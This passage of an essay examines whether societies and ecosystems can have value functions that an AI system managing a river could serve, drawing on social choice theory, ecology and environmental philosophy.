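More recently, Jackson and Yariv (2018) found in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that the problem extends beyond consumer demand. They studied populations whose members have the same type of utility function but differ in one characteristic, such as patience or risk aversion, and asked whether a single person of that type could represent the group's weighted average utility. When people consume separately, this is possible only if utility is linear in consumption, which economists almost never assume.

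Suppose two townspeople share a reward, and their risk aversion on a standard measure is 0.2 and 0.8, whatever the size of the reward. If we add their utilities with equal weights, the pair's risk aversion is 0.5 when the reward is 1 and about 0.24 when it is 100, so the pair becomes less risk-averse as the reward grows even though neither person does.

Jackson and Yariv rule out the engineer's shortcut of describing the valley as if it were one more resident with average tastes. The pair still has a utility function, since the weighted sum is one.

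### Markets that nobody can exploit

Some AI researchers have a more abstract reason to expect a society to have a utility function. Coherence theorems say, roughly, that a system either maximises some utility function or wastes resources, often in ways that outsiders can exploit. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, which suggests that they maximise something, but John Wentworth once argued that they don't, as he recounts in *Why Not Subagents?*. What a market does depends on how wealth is divided among its traders, which depends on past trades. In the seed example, too, the totals would change if one farmer had more of the money. Wentworth concluded that a market has no preference between some of its possible states and stays where it is, so outsiders have nothing to exploit.

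He illustrates this with two friends who have to share a pizza, and who swap it for another only if both agree.

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose two friends, John and David, share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any switch to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch away from it. No utility function describes the pair's preferences. If we treat the pair's lack of preference between two toppings as a tie, anchovy ties with both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni must then tie with each other, although both friends prefer pepperoni.

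Wentworth has since withdrawn the argument, because the friends can do better by signing a contract. John promises to accept a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises to accept one from anchovy to pepperoni. If each swap comes up once, the amount of anchovy stays the same and one mushroom pizza becomes a pepperoni pizza, which gives each of them an extra point. If one swap comes up more often than the other, they can randomise whether each promise applies, with odds that keep the amount of anchovy the same. According to *Why Not Subagents?*, members of any such group have a reason to keep signing contracts until the group behaves like a single utility maximiser. If real markets haven't reached this point, somebody could earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

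In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, a reader objected that the argument assumes a short-sighted rule, under which the group turns down any swap that one member dislikes at that moment. A group that planned ahead might avoid the loss without ever ranking anchovy against the other two. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* separates two standards: never losing resources to an outsider, and never passing up a guaranteed gain. A system that meets the first might still fail the second. It might refuse to trade one mushroom for one pepper and also refuse to trade one pepper for two mushrooms, even though accepting both trades would gain it a mushroom for nothing. Only a system that meets both standards must have a utility function.

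Even if the later argument is right, it is of little use to the river manager. Farmers and townspeople who could bargain over everything might end up with a common ranking, but which ranking depends on the bargain they make, and the manager can't infer its terms from their behaviour before they make it. The argument also assumes that the parties expect the same future offers and can hold each other to their promises.

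### Combining rankings

If behaviour is a poor guide to the valley's values, the buyer can ask the residents and combine their answers. The Marquis de Condorcet found a problem with combining answers in 1785. Suppose three residents rank three plans for the river.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Irrigate | Store | Leave |
| Fisher | Store | Leave | Irrigate |
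| Swimmer | Leave | Irrigate | Store |

Two of the three prefer irrigating to storing the water, two prefer storing it to leaving it in the river, and two prefer leaving it in the river to irrigating. A river manager that followed the majority on each pair could keep switching plans forever, with majority support for every change. If it stopped after two votes, whoever chose the order of the votes would have chosen the plan. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent, as happens with judgments in the discursive dilemma.

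In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't a defect of majority voting alone. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, no rule for turning their rankings into a ranking for society meets all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces a complete and consistent social ranking from any combination of individual rankings.
- **Pareto principle.** If everyone ranks one option above another, so does society.
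- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How society ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **No dictator.** There is nobody whose strict preferences society always follows.

Majority voting on pairs fails the first condition, as the example of the three residents shows. A points system meets the first condition but fails the third. Suppose each member of a council of five gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her third. Three members rank irrigate first, store second and leave third, and two rank store first, leave second and irrigate third. Storing wins with seven points to irrigation's six. If the two members move irrigation up from last to second place, irrigation wins with eight points to seven. The council's ranking of irrigating and storing has reversed, although no member has changed her own ranking of the two.

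The first condition is often the easiest to relax. If the only question is how much water to leave in the river, and each resident likes a level less the further it is from her favourite, majority preferences don't form a cycle. But many decisions in the valley also involve money and wildlife, so the options don't lie on a single line.

Korinek and Balwit respond to Arrow by abandoning a complete ranking. They would count an AI system as socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings that people generally agree on, and they treat rights as a common way of recording such agreement. Where people disagree, society might let the system's operator choose or settle the question politically. They expect larger groups to agree on less. The three residents agree on nothing, so this standard would allow the river manager to choose any of the three plans.

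Korinek and Balwit suggest accepting near-universal agreement instead of full agreement to get more guidance, but this can bring Condorcet's problem back. Suppose ten farmers rank ten watering schedules. The first ranks them from 1 to 10, the second ranks them from 2 to 10 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and ends with 1 and 2, and so on. Nine of the ten farmers then prefer schedule 1 to 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on up to 10, but nine also prefer 10 to 1. Preferences this neatly arranged are unlikely, but they show that a 90% threshold doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking.

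### Combining strengths of preference

John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result in 1955 by starting with more information. We can't tell from a ranking whether the farmer slightly prefers irrigating to storing or would lose her farm without irrigation, but we can learn this from her choices between gambles. If she would be equally happy with storing the water for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of irrigating and a 10% chance of leaving the water in the river, we can score irrigating at 1, leaving at 0 and storing at 0.9.

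Harsanyi assumed that each person chooses among gambles by expected utility, meaning the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. He assumed that society should rank gambles in the same way, and that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too. From these assumptions he proved that society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

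W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

If society also prefers one gamble to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects, it can give everyone a positive weight.

| | Irrigate | Store | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fisher | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Swimmer | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Sum if the swimmer counts double | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

With equal weights the cycle disappears and storing wins. This doesn't contradict Arrow, because the rules he considers use only rankings, while Harsanyi's sum uses strengths of preference. Suppose the swimmer comes to like irrigation almost as much as leaving the water alone, and her score for it rises from 0.5 to 0.95. All three residents still rank the plans as before, but the sum for irrigation rises to 1.95 and overtakes the sum for storing. Arrow's third condition forbids this reversal, since nobody's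 ranking of the two plans has changed.

The last row shows a drawback of Harsanyi's method, which is that the result depends on the weights. If the swimmer counts double, leaving the water in the river wins. Choosing the weights requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and preferences over gambles don't provide that comparison because each person has her own scale. Scoring everyone's best plan at 1 and worst at 0 isn't neutral, since it treats a farmer who might lose her livelihood like a swimmer who might lose a pleasant afternoon. An engineer who writes W into the river manager has to choose the weights and defend that choice.

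Korinek and Balwit warn that a sum of utilities may lead to outcomes that are worse for everyone than some alternative. With positive weights, this can't happen if the system maximises the sum, because an option that everyone prefers always has a higher total. It can happen if the system measures people's utilities badly or doesn't consider the better option.

Harsanyi's assumption about society is more open to dispute. An objection from the economist Peter Diamond applies if the river has just enough spare water to save one of two identical farms. By Harsanyi's formula, giving the water to the first farm is as good as tossing a coin for it, because the expected total is the same, but many people would say the coin toss is fairer. A defender of the formula can answer that the farmers want to be treated fairly, among other things, but then the engineer has to count how the manager made its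 decision as part of the outcome. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. If the farmer expects a drought and the fisher expects rain, they may both favour the same plan for incompatible reasons, and it is unclear whether the manager should treat this as agreement.

A society can therefore have a value function in the second sense, but someone has to build it. The residents' preferences are only part of the input, and whoever builds the function chooses the weights.

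### Countries and the people in them

A developer who doesn't want to combine individual values might give an AI system a value profile for each country. This is reasonable only if people in the same country are fairly alike. In 2011 the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz compared three large international surveys of values. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and most of the variation was among people within the same country.

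If 60% of people in one country put tradition above personal freedom, and 40% do in another country of the same size, then two people from different countries will disagree about this 52% of the time, compared with 48% for two people from the same country. Only 4% of the variation in this value lies between the countries. An AI system that gave everyone the same answer would suit 50% of its users. One that applied each country's majority view would suit 60%, and one that asked each user would do much better.

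A small gap between two countries' average values can still lead to very different laws. If both countries decide by majority, one may protect tradition and the other personal freedom, even though people disagree nearly as much within each country as between the two. A system that learned national values from laws or official statements would exaggerate how much the two peoples differ and miss the large minority in each country.

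Researchers have only begun to measure such things for AI. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, found methods for measuring alignment between AI systems and different cultures underdeveloped, and they object to treating humanity as a monolith. They define misalignment in a population as the probability that two members picked at random hold incompatible goals on some issue. With n members and two incompatible goals, held by groups of a and b members, it is

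2ab / n(n − 1)

For the valley's ten farmers and twelve townspeople, this gives a misalignment of 240/462, or 52%, on where the water should go. If everyone wants protection from floods, misalignment on that issue is zero, and the average over both issues is 26%. The measure can also give less weight to issues that people don't care about.

The measure counts people and AI systems alike, so we can add the river manager as a twenty-third member. Misalignment over water is then 52.2% if the manager sides with the farmers and 51.4% if it sides with the townspeople. These scores are close even though the resulting decisions are very different, because the manager counts as one member among many even when it controls the gates. Kierans and colleagues measure how divided a population is, which is useful to know before anyone speaks of the valley's values. But an engineer who tried to minimise the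 score would learn mainly that joining the larger side lowers it.

### Goods that belong to nobody in particular

One objection to all these attempts is that they start with individuals. Some of what a society values, such as a language or trust between strangers, doesn't belong to any individual. A language is of little use with only one speaker, and a person can't have her own share of public trust as she can of the water. An engineer who lists what each resident wants for herself may miss such goods.

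People's behaviour can fail to reveal what they value. Suppose the valley has its own dialect. Each family finds it slightly more convenient to speak the national language at home, and each family that switches makes the dialect less useful to the rest. After two generations the dialect is gone, although everyone would have preferred to keep it. This is Pigou's problem again, and an observer who inferred the valley's values from behaviour would wrongly conclude that its residents didn't care about the dialect. But a value function built from individuals can still include the dialect, because a resident's utility can depend on what happens to the whole valley as well as on what she gets herself.

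A stronger version of the reply is that this doesn't capture what people care about. A resident who picks up litter in an empty park may think about what would happen if everyone left litter, or what people in her town do, without ever comparing her own gains and losses. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that people often reason this way about voting and cooperation, and they think models of individual preference fit such reasoning badly. If we say that people bow in greeting because they get a private reward from it, we leave out that bowing is how they show respect.

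This supports adding shared goods to the specification, and asking residents about them in terms of "us" as well as "me". It doesn't yet show that the valley has values beyond those of its people. That would require a shared good that matters even when no person, present or future, benefits from it or cares about it. Some people believe this about languages, but they would have to explain to whom the river manager's designers owed the dialect's survival if every speaker had gladly given it up and none of their descendants missed it.

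### Aligning the institutions too

Edelman and colleagues make shared goods part of a larger proposal, "full-stack alignment", which means aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. They argue that aligning an AI system with the organisation that runs it isn't enough, because the organisation's own goals may conflict with what people value. The "stack" runs from individual users through AI systems and companies to markets and governments, and almost all of what a user wants can be lost between its levels. For example, a user wants meaningful connection with other people, but the recommendation system measures this as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

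A farmer in the valley wants a healthy crop, but the irrigation company measures success by water deliveries and its investors measure it by fees. A river manager perfectly aligned with the company would sell water to a farmer whose soil already has too much. Edelman and colleagues discuss one remedy, an AI intermediary that bargains for many customers at once and pays suppliers according to how much those customers benefit by their own standards. The farmers' intermediary might pay the company for healthy fields instead of for water.

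Edelman and colleagues want institutions to reflect what people value, but they reject utility functions and preference rankings as the way to represent it. A ranking mixes values with habit, addiction and social pressure, and it leaves out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings make this look like a difference in taste, even though each group has arguments that might persuade the other. Economists have tried to repair preferences by excluding choices that people make when addicted or badly informed, but they first have to decide what counts as a distortion, and they can't determine that from the preferences alone.

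Writing values down as plain text, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, doesn't satisfy them either. Suppose an AI system is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The word "helpful" doesn't settle whether to help her pass by giving the answers or help her learn by refusing, so the system may decide differently each time.

Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which include some account of what a value is, how it relates to other values and what would count as improving on it. Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks each person what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response, and records the answer as a value.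 Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one of these values to another in that situation has become wiser. Their judgments form a graph, from which an algorithm picks the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't picked.

That is an encouraging result on a question that bitterly divides Americans. But people can find a procedure fair even if it misdescribes what they value. Some participants began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and, after reflection, ended up attending to whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. Edelman and colleagues think this gets past a slogan to the value behind it. A believer might say that the authority of scripture was her value, and that the interview replaced it with one that more people could accept.

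The method also has to combine judgments from different people. Three groups could rank three values the way the farmer, the fisher and the swimmer rank the three plans. Majorities would then judge the first value wiser than the second, the second wiser than the third, and the third wiser than the first, and the algorithm's designers would have to decide how to break the cycle. Such cycles may be rarer when people give reasons, since hearing each other's arguments sometimes changes their minds, but there is little evidence so far about how often this happens. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

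## Do ecosystems have goals or interests?

The longest list of parties for the river manager includes the river ecosystem, which would then need its own value function. Ecologists argued about something similar a century ago. In 1916 the American botanist Frederic Clements described a plant community as an organism that is born, grows, matures and dies. He thought that after a fire it passes through a fixed sequence of stages, from weeds to shrubs to trees, until it reaches the adult form that the climate allows. On this view, a forest regrowing after a fire is much like a lizard regrowing its tail.

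Henry Gleason replied in 1926 that a plant community is mostly a coincidence. Wind and animals scatter seeds, and each species survives where the conditions suit it, so plants live side by side where their needs happen to overlap. If Clements was right, whole groups of species should give way to other groups higher up a mountain, whereas if Gleason was right, species should drop out one at a time. Robert Whittaker counted trees in the Great Smoky Mountains in 1947 and found that species mostly came and went separately, which favours Gleason.

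Arthur Tansley, a British botanist, introduced the word "ecosystem" in 1935, partly to replace Clements's idea of the plant community as an organism. An ecosystem includes the soil, water and climate as well as the living things. Tansley thought ecologists isolate these systems mentally to study them, although the systems overlap in nature. For the river manager, the wetland might end at the last reeds, the flood line or the edge of the catchment. Whether the ecosystem has recovered from a flood could depend on which boundary an engineer chooses.

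### What competing plants maximise

Gleason's view doesn't rule out a community that behaves as if it had a goal. The ecologist Robert MacArthur showed around 1970 that species that only compete with each other can jointly maximise something. In a simple version of his model, species i has Nᵢ plants, and

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(kᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼNⱼ)

Here kᵢ is how fast the species would grow on empty ground, and αᵢⱼ is how much each plant of species j slows the growth of species i. Suppose that competition is symmetric, so that any two species slow each other equally. Now define

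F = Σᵢ kᵢNᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼNᵢNⱼ

The slope of F with respect to Nᵢ is kᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼNⱼ, which is also the growth rate per plant of species i. A species therefore spreads when its spreading raises F and shrinks when its shrinking raises F. Adding up the effects of all the species gives

dF/dt = Σᵢ Nᵢ(kᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼNⱼ)²

No term in this sum can be negative, so F never falls.

Suppose a meadow contains a native grass with k = 6, and a weed with k = 10 arrives. Each thousand plants slows the growth of its own species by 1 and of the other species by 1.5. The grass alone settles at 6 thousand plants, where F is 18. The first weeds grow at a rate of 10 − 1.5 × 6 = 1, so they spread. The meadow ends up with 10 thousand weeds and no grass, and F rises to 50. A river manager that treated F as the meadow's value function would therefore help the weed wipe out the grass. Like the potential function of Pigou's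 traffic, F is useful for prediction but a poor thing to serve.

MacArthur's own function is harder to interpret. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) describes it as a quantity, Q, that competing consumers minimise. Q is the consumers' total upkeep plus a measure of the gap between how fast each resource renews itself and how heavily they use it. According to the lectures, Q has no intuitive meaning except in special cases. *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle* (2019) describes the same models from the side of the resources. Among the states in which no other available species could invade, the community settles in the one that disturbs its environment least. One observer could therefore say that a community is trying to match its consumption to the supply, another could say that it is trying to leave its surroundings alone, and both would predict the same populations.

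None of this requires the species to help each other. *Community-level cohesion without cooperation* (2015) proves for a related model that competing species always reach the single maximum of one function, whatever their initial numbers. If someone changed the soil, the plant populations in such a model would shift to a new maximum, so they could pass a causal test like the one Kenton and colleagues propose.

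The result does require symmetry, and predators and prey don't affect each other symmetrically. In the basic model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, x is the number of minnows and y the number of pike:

dx/dt = x(a − by)

dy/dt = y(cx − d)

In a model of a lake with pike and minnows, the pike multiply when minnows are plentiful. They then eat the minnows faster than the minnows can breed, run short of food and starve, and the minnows recover. The two populations return exactly to where they started and repeat the cycle forever. There is therefore no measure of the populations that the lake always increases, because any such measure would be back at its starting value after each full cycle.

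Whether a community seems to pursue a goal therefore depends on how its members interact. The contrast is less sharp in more realistic models. If the minnows also compete with each other for food, the cycles die down and both populations settle at fixed levels. Mathematicians can then find a function that decreases as the populations approach those levels. But this function only measures how far the populations are from those levels, and mathematicians can construct a similar one for any system that reliably comes to rest, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

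### Goals and byproducts

The philosopher Harley Cahen argued in 1988 that ecosystems have no interests because they have no genuine goals. He granted that plants might have both, since a plant persistently pursues its own biological ends. But he distinguished a system's goals from the byproducts of its parts pursuing their own ends. For example, hearts exist because they pump blood, and their thumping sound is a byproduct, so a heart that pumped silently would not have failed.

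Reeds in the valley's wetland take up fertiliser that washes off the fields, so the water flows out cleaner than it came in. Each reed takes up nutrients because it needs them to grow. We can explain the cleaner water completely by adding up what the reeds do, without saying that the wetland is trying to clean it. If clean water were the wetland's goal, we might expect the reeds to keep removing fertiliser even when this no longer benefited them.

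Cahen allowed one exception. If natural selection acted on whole communities, favouring some over others because of what they do as communities, then their members' behaviour could exist for the sake of the whole. He thought that mainstream ecology and evolutionary theory gave little reason to believe that selection works this way. A wetland that cleans water well doesn't have more offspring than one that cleans it badly, because wetlands don't have offspring in any ordinary sense.

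Researchers can make communities reproduce in the laboratory. In 2000, William Swenson and colleagues grew thale cress in sterilised soil to which they had added a little living soil. They then used soil from the pots with the heaviest plants to start the next round of pots, and in a separate line they used soil from the pots with the lightest plants. Every round began with seeds from the same stock, so the soil community could change over time but the plants could not evolve. *Phyto-microbiome to mitigate abiotic stress in crop plants*, a review, describes selection of this kind over 16 generations. The lines came to differ in plant weight, which showed that a soil community can pass on its effects to the communities that descend from it.

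Later experiments have had to separate this effect from chance. *Multi-Generation Ecosystem Selection of Rhizosphere Microbial Communities* reports eight generations of selection on two varieties of thale cress. The researchers left out fertiliser so that the plants would depend more on their microbes. Both the mix of microbes and plant weight responded, most clearly after the fourth and fifth generations. But plant weight also varied widely from one generation to the next, and did so in much the same way in sterile soil without added microbes. Small changes in the growth chamber or the potting soil may have caused this variation.

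Moving soil from pot to pot also changes a community by itself, since it favours microbes that survive the move. *Selection pressure on the rhizosphere microbiome can alter nitrogen use efficiency* describes an experiment that controlled for this, using a fast-growing relative of the turnip. The researchers passed on soil from the heaviest plants in one line and from randomly chosen plants in another. A third line received frozen samples of microbes, which had no chance to adapt. Each line had 15 pots, and each generation grew for ten days. The researchers found that selection could change how efficiently the plants used nitrogen and how much seed they produced. *Microbiome Selection Could Spur Next-Generation Plant Breeding Strategies*, an earlier review, lists drought tolerance and flowering time among the other traits researchers have shifted this way.

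These experiments show that selection on whole communities can work, so Cahen's exception covers some real cases. They don't show that it happens in a wetland, because the researchers chose and copied the communities. The researchers also set the goal of growing heavier plants, so a selected soil community resembles the thermostat, whose apparent goal comes from the people who designed it. The most likely natural cases are communities that live inside an animal and pass from parent to offspring, because the animal's reproduction also copies them.

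Even selection might not be enough to make an ecosystem an agent. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that biologists can treat an evolved thing as an agent only if its traits contribute to a single overall goal. An animal's heart and liver mostly meet this requirement because neither can leave descendants unless the whole animal does. A pike's teeth help it catch minnows, and a minnow's speed helps it escape pike, so these traits work against each other. The microbes in a selected pot also keep competing for food, however well the plant grows. The growers' association has members with conflicting aims too, but it has by-laws for reaching a joint decision, and the lake has no comparable procedure.

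### Replies on behalf of ecosystems

Cahen's argument depends on a clear line between organisms, which natural selection shapes, and larger wholes, which it doesn't. Defenders of ecosystems answer that biology no longer provides such a line, because biologists have split the question of what selection acts on into several. If biologists ask what makes copies of itself, the usual answer is genes. If they ask what succeeds or fails in its environment, the answer can include organisms, groups and perhaps ecosystems. If they ask what accumulates adaptations, the answer may be species. None of these answers includes organisms but excludes every larger whole. Organisms also look less like single things than they once did, since thousands of kinds of bacteria live in a human body and help to run it.

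A second problem is that evolutionary history can be a bad guide to what is good for something now. A fish may return to the stream where its ancestors bred and die there because the water has become too warm. Selection shaped it to return, but returning is hardly good for it. An account based on history would also imply that a natural bacterium has interests but an identical one built in a laboratory does not.

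These replies weaken the case that only organisms have interests, but they don't establish that ecosystems have any. A defender still has to explain what would be good for the wetland itself, as opposed to what people like about it. Conservationists once used its past state as a rough answer. As the climate warms, the plants that used to grow there may no longer survive, so restoring the old wetland and helping the present one do well can require different actions.

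A more direct approach infers interests from how a thing works. The function of a tree's roots is to draw up water, so watering the tree is good for it, whatever anyone else wants. But a kitchen knife's edge also has a function, which is to cut, and few people believe that blunting a knife harms it. Moosavi explains in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* that the usual answer is that a knife's functions come from its makers, while a tree's are its own. The philosopher Gary Varner based the difference on natural selection. Moosavi objects that Varner doesn't explain why natural selection should matter. Varner's account also excludes living things that biologists have engineered, and it might include clay crystals, some of which arguably meet the conditions for natural selection.

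John Basl accepts the consequence that machines have interests too. *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* argues that even if present machines have such interests, these make no practical difference to how we should treat them. Anyone who adds the wetland to the specification because of its functions also has to consider the river manager, whose parts work together towards an end at least as clearly as the wetland's do. If the river manager's interests are too slight to matter in practice, anyone who adds the wetland needs a further reason to think that its interests matter more.

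Moosavi proposes to save the argument with an account of functions that doesn't reduce them to something else, such as a history of selection. She acknowledges that this makes the argument more limited, and she expects her answer to exclude ecosystems along with machines.

Moosavi notes that Dussault named the objection about machines the *reductio ad artificium*. Someone who accepts it can still defend ecosystems by claiming that they have health instead of welfare. Health and welfare can differ even in animals. A honeybee usually dies after using her sting, so a bee with a defective sting might live longer and suffer less. She would be better off but less healthy, in the sense that one of her parts doesn't work normally. If health means that parts work normally, then trees can have it, and perhaps wetlands can too, without our having to claim that things go well or badly for them. But this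 defense leaves open why health should give anyone a claim on us if nobody is better off for it. It also assumes that the wetland's parts have functions within the wetland, which Cahen denied.

### Can anything be good for a wetland?

Sentientists believe that only beings that can have good or bad experiences have interests that matter morally. *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems*, by the organisation Animal Ethics, defends this view against the philosopher Lawrence Johnson, who holds that an ecosystem, like a person, has an interest in its life processes working together. Animal Ethics answers that we have this interest only because our bodies make good experiences possible. If someone fell into an irreversible coma, her heart and lungs might work as well as before, but she would no longer have any interest in their working.

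Many people share this intuition, but a defender of plants can say that the comatose woman still has a biological interest in her heart's working, and that we ignore it because so much else that mattered to her is gone. The ecosystem's case is also weaker than hers because her organs work together to keep one body alive, while Johnson has to show that pike, minnows and reeds work together in a similar way. Animal Ethics adds that ecosystems change constantly, so keeping one stable usually takes deliberate intervention. If the wetland rarely stays as it is on its own, it is hard to see why it would have an interest in doing so.

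In *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, Newman makes a recent sceptical argument that doesn't depend on sentience alone. He is replying to the Conguillío Statement, in which 33 ecologists called on their profession to consider the intrinsic value of ecosystems. He points out that "intrinsic value" can mean two things. It can mean that people value an ecosystem for its own sake, as they might value a painting. Someone who burns the painting wrongs the people who love it, not the painting. It can also mean that the ecosystem has a value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude, so that destroying it wrongs the ecosystem. Newman accepts the first claim but thinks nobody has adequately defended the second.

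His main reason is that an ecosystem can function well or badly without anything going well or badly for it. A "healthy" wetland may be stable and quick to recover, but so may a sewage plant. He also rejects several arguments that ecosystems matter for their own sake. An ecosystem may contain animals that do, but a whole doesn't always share the properties of its parts. An ecosystem may also produce such animals, but this only makes it useful to them. Rarity may strengthen other reasons to protect an ecosystem, but it isn't a reason by itself.

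Newman also asks what would follow if he were wrong. He imagines officials protecting a rainforest for its own sake by banning the hunting and clearing on which an Indigenous community has lived for generations. If the forest and the community both have intrinsic value, the officials can't infer from that alone which should take priority. Likewise, the river manager can't work out how to divide the water just from knowing that the farmers and the townspeople both matter. But people can say how a loss would affect them, and they can bargain. To weigh the forest's loss against theirs, someone would first have to decide what counts as a loss to the forest.

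### Protecting a wetland that has no wishes

A specification can protect the wetland without attributing a value function to it. The simplest reason to protect it is that people care about it. If the townspeople want the wetland to survive, whether or not they visit it, the river manager can already take that into account along with everything else they want. Listing the wetland as a separate party would then count the same concern twice. But the wetland could lose its protection if the townspeople stopped caring.

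The animals in the wetland provide another reason. If a heron or a fish can suffer, it has interests whatever the townspeople think. An engineer can often roughly infer these interests from what the animals avoid, what they eat and when they fall ill. But their interests may conflict, since what helps the pike harms the minnows. And if a concrete reservoir kept the same fish alive and well, the fish's interests would give no reason to prefer the wetland.

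The law offers a third way. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, as a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, and nobody had to prove that the river has goals. Two people act and speak for it through an office called Te Pou Tupua. The Māori tribes connected with the river nominate one, and the government nominates the other. Their duties include protecting the river's health and wellbeing, and the law sets out the values that should guide them. Many Māori regard the river as a living ancestor, so for them the law recognises something that was already true. Someone who doesn't share this belief can still follow the law and deal with Te Pou Tupua.

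Williams (2025), in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature*, sets out the argument that something without interests can't hold rights. On this argument, a right protects its holder's interest, and only sentient beings have interests of the relevant kind. Rivers aren't sentient, so they can't hold rights. Williams thinks the usual replies have problems. One reply is that rivers can feel, but few people outside traditions such as the Māori one would accept that. Another is that rivers have goals, which is open to Cahen's objection about byproducts and the objection about machines.

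Williams instead questions the assumption that a right must rest on its holder's interests alone. On a strict reading, those interests must be important enough by themselves to create a duty. Companies, universities and states would then lose their rights too, since none of them is sentient, and few critics of river rights want that. On a looser reading, a right can depend partly on how it benefits others. A journalist has a right to protect her sources largely because the public needs a free press, yet the duty to respect that right is owed to her. In the same way, people could owe duties to a river because protecting it benefits others.

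The journalist is an imperfect parallel because the public's interest reinforces a professional interest she already has, and a critic could say that a river has no interest to reinforce. Companies are a better comparison, and the law has given them rights for centuries without settling whether anything is good for a company itself. List and Pettit would add that those rights should depend on what is good for people.

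Williams grants that we don't naturally owe a river anything in the way we owe it to a person not to torture her. We may still have a duty to protect the river that isn't yet owed to anyone in particular, and an institution can turn it into a duty to the river. He thinks such a duty could be as serious as any other, and that respect for the river could justify it, as well as usefulness to people. If the valley had a law creating this duty, the river manager would have to respect the river's rights, but it would learn what those rights require from the law and the guardians, without having to infer what the river wants.

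### Designing AI for the biosphere

Korecki (2024), in *Biospheric AI*, wants AI systems to take account of all life on Earth, and criticizes most alignment work for considering only human values. His main argument starts from the widely accepted premise that AI should not harm humans. Humans depend on the biosphere for food, water and oxygen, so harming the biosphere harms humans. AI should therefore not harm the biosphere. He proposes this as a minimum because he thinks it is easier to tell what damages the biosphere than what makes it flourish.

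The second step needs more support than Korecki gives it. He compares humans in the biosphere to cells in an organ, which extends Clements's idea of an organism to the whole planet. People depend on the biosphere as a whole, but it doesn't follow that every harm to some part of it harms them. For example, farmers have drained many wetlands and fed people from the land. Korecki can reply that such gains often lead to harm later, but he would have to show this case by case, and the argument would still justify protecting the biosphere only as far as people need it. He also offers an argument that doesn't depend on human needs, but it has to assume that the biosphere has moral rights.

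His definition of harm allows for predators, since death is a normal part of natural cycles. Harming the biosphere means cutting those cycles or destroying its systems faster than they can recover. He also defines harm more simply, as a reduction in how many living beings these systems can support. This simpler version would mislead someone managing a lake. If fertiliser flows in, algae multiply by the billion, and the fish may suffocate when the algae die and rot. By a plain count of living beings, the lake might have improved. To get the expected answer, someone has to decide how much a fish counts compared with an alga, because the lake itself doesn't provide that weighting.

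The designs that Korecki suggests have similar gaps. One design is a feedback loop that informs an AI system directly about the state of the biosphere. Sensors could show the river manager that the water holds less oxygen than last year, but the manager would still need a standard for judging whether that is worse, because less oxygen is bad for trout but good for some bacteria.

Another is to make the AI system itself depend on the biosphere, so that the system has no reason to destroy it. Korecki imagines a system with a body that works only while certain natural cycles continue, and that decomposes at the end of its life. This would give the system a motive to protect those cycles without any need to know what the biosphere wants. But the system would have this motive only for the parts of the biosphere it depends on, which may be much less than the whole. For example, a system that managed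 a river and ran on electricity from its current would have a reason to keep the water moving, but not to protect the life in it.

A third design would base the AI's values on preferences that animals communicate. Researchers are using machine learning to decode the calls of sperm whales and other species, and Korecki hopes that people will one day be able to ask animals for their preferences and build AI that respects them. He notes that this will require large, well-labelled collections of recordings for each species, and that animals also communicate through movement and smell. Being able to ask would greatly help designers account for the interests of individual animals. It wouldn't reveal the goals or interests of the biosphere, because predators and prey, such as pike and minnows, would ask for different things. The designers would have to combine the animals' answers, which raises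 all the difficulties of combining people's, and find some way to include species that can't answer. Korecki also discusses research on chemical exchanges between plants and fungi, though whether these amount to communication is still controversial.

Finally, he suggests that language models could act as guardians for animals and ecosystems. They would apply the relevant law, receive data on the places in their care and argue for them in court. He points out that human guardians are imperfect and that nobody can be sure how well they represent nature's interests. But a language model would have the same problem. It would learn to speak for a wetland from what people have written about wetlands, and nobody would have an independent account of the wetland's interests to check it against. The two people who speak for the Whanganui can at least explain themselves to the tribes and the government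 that nominated them.

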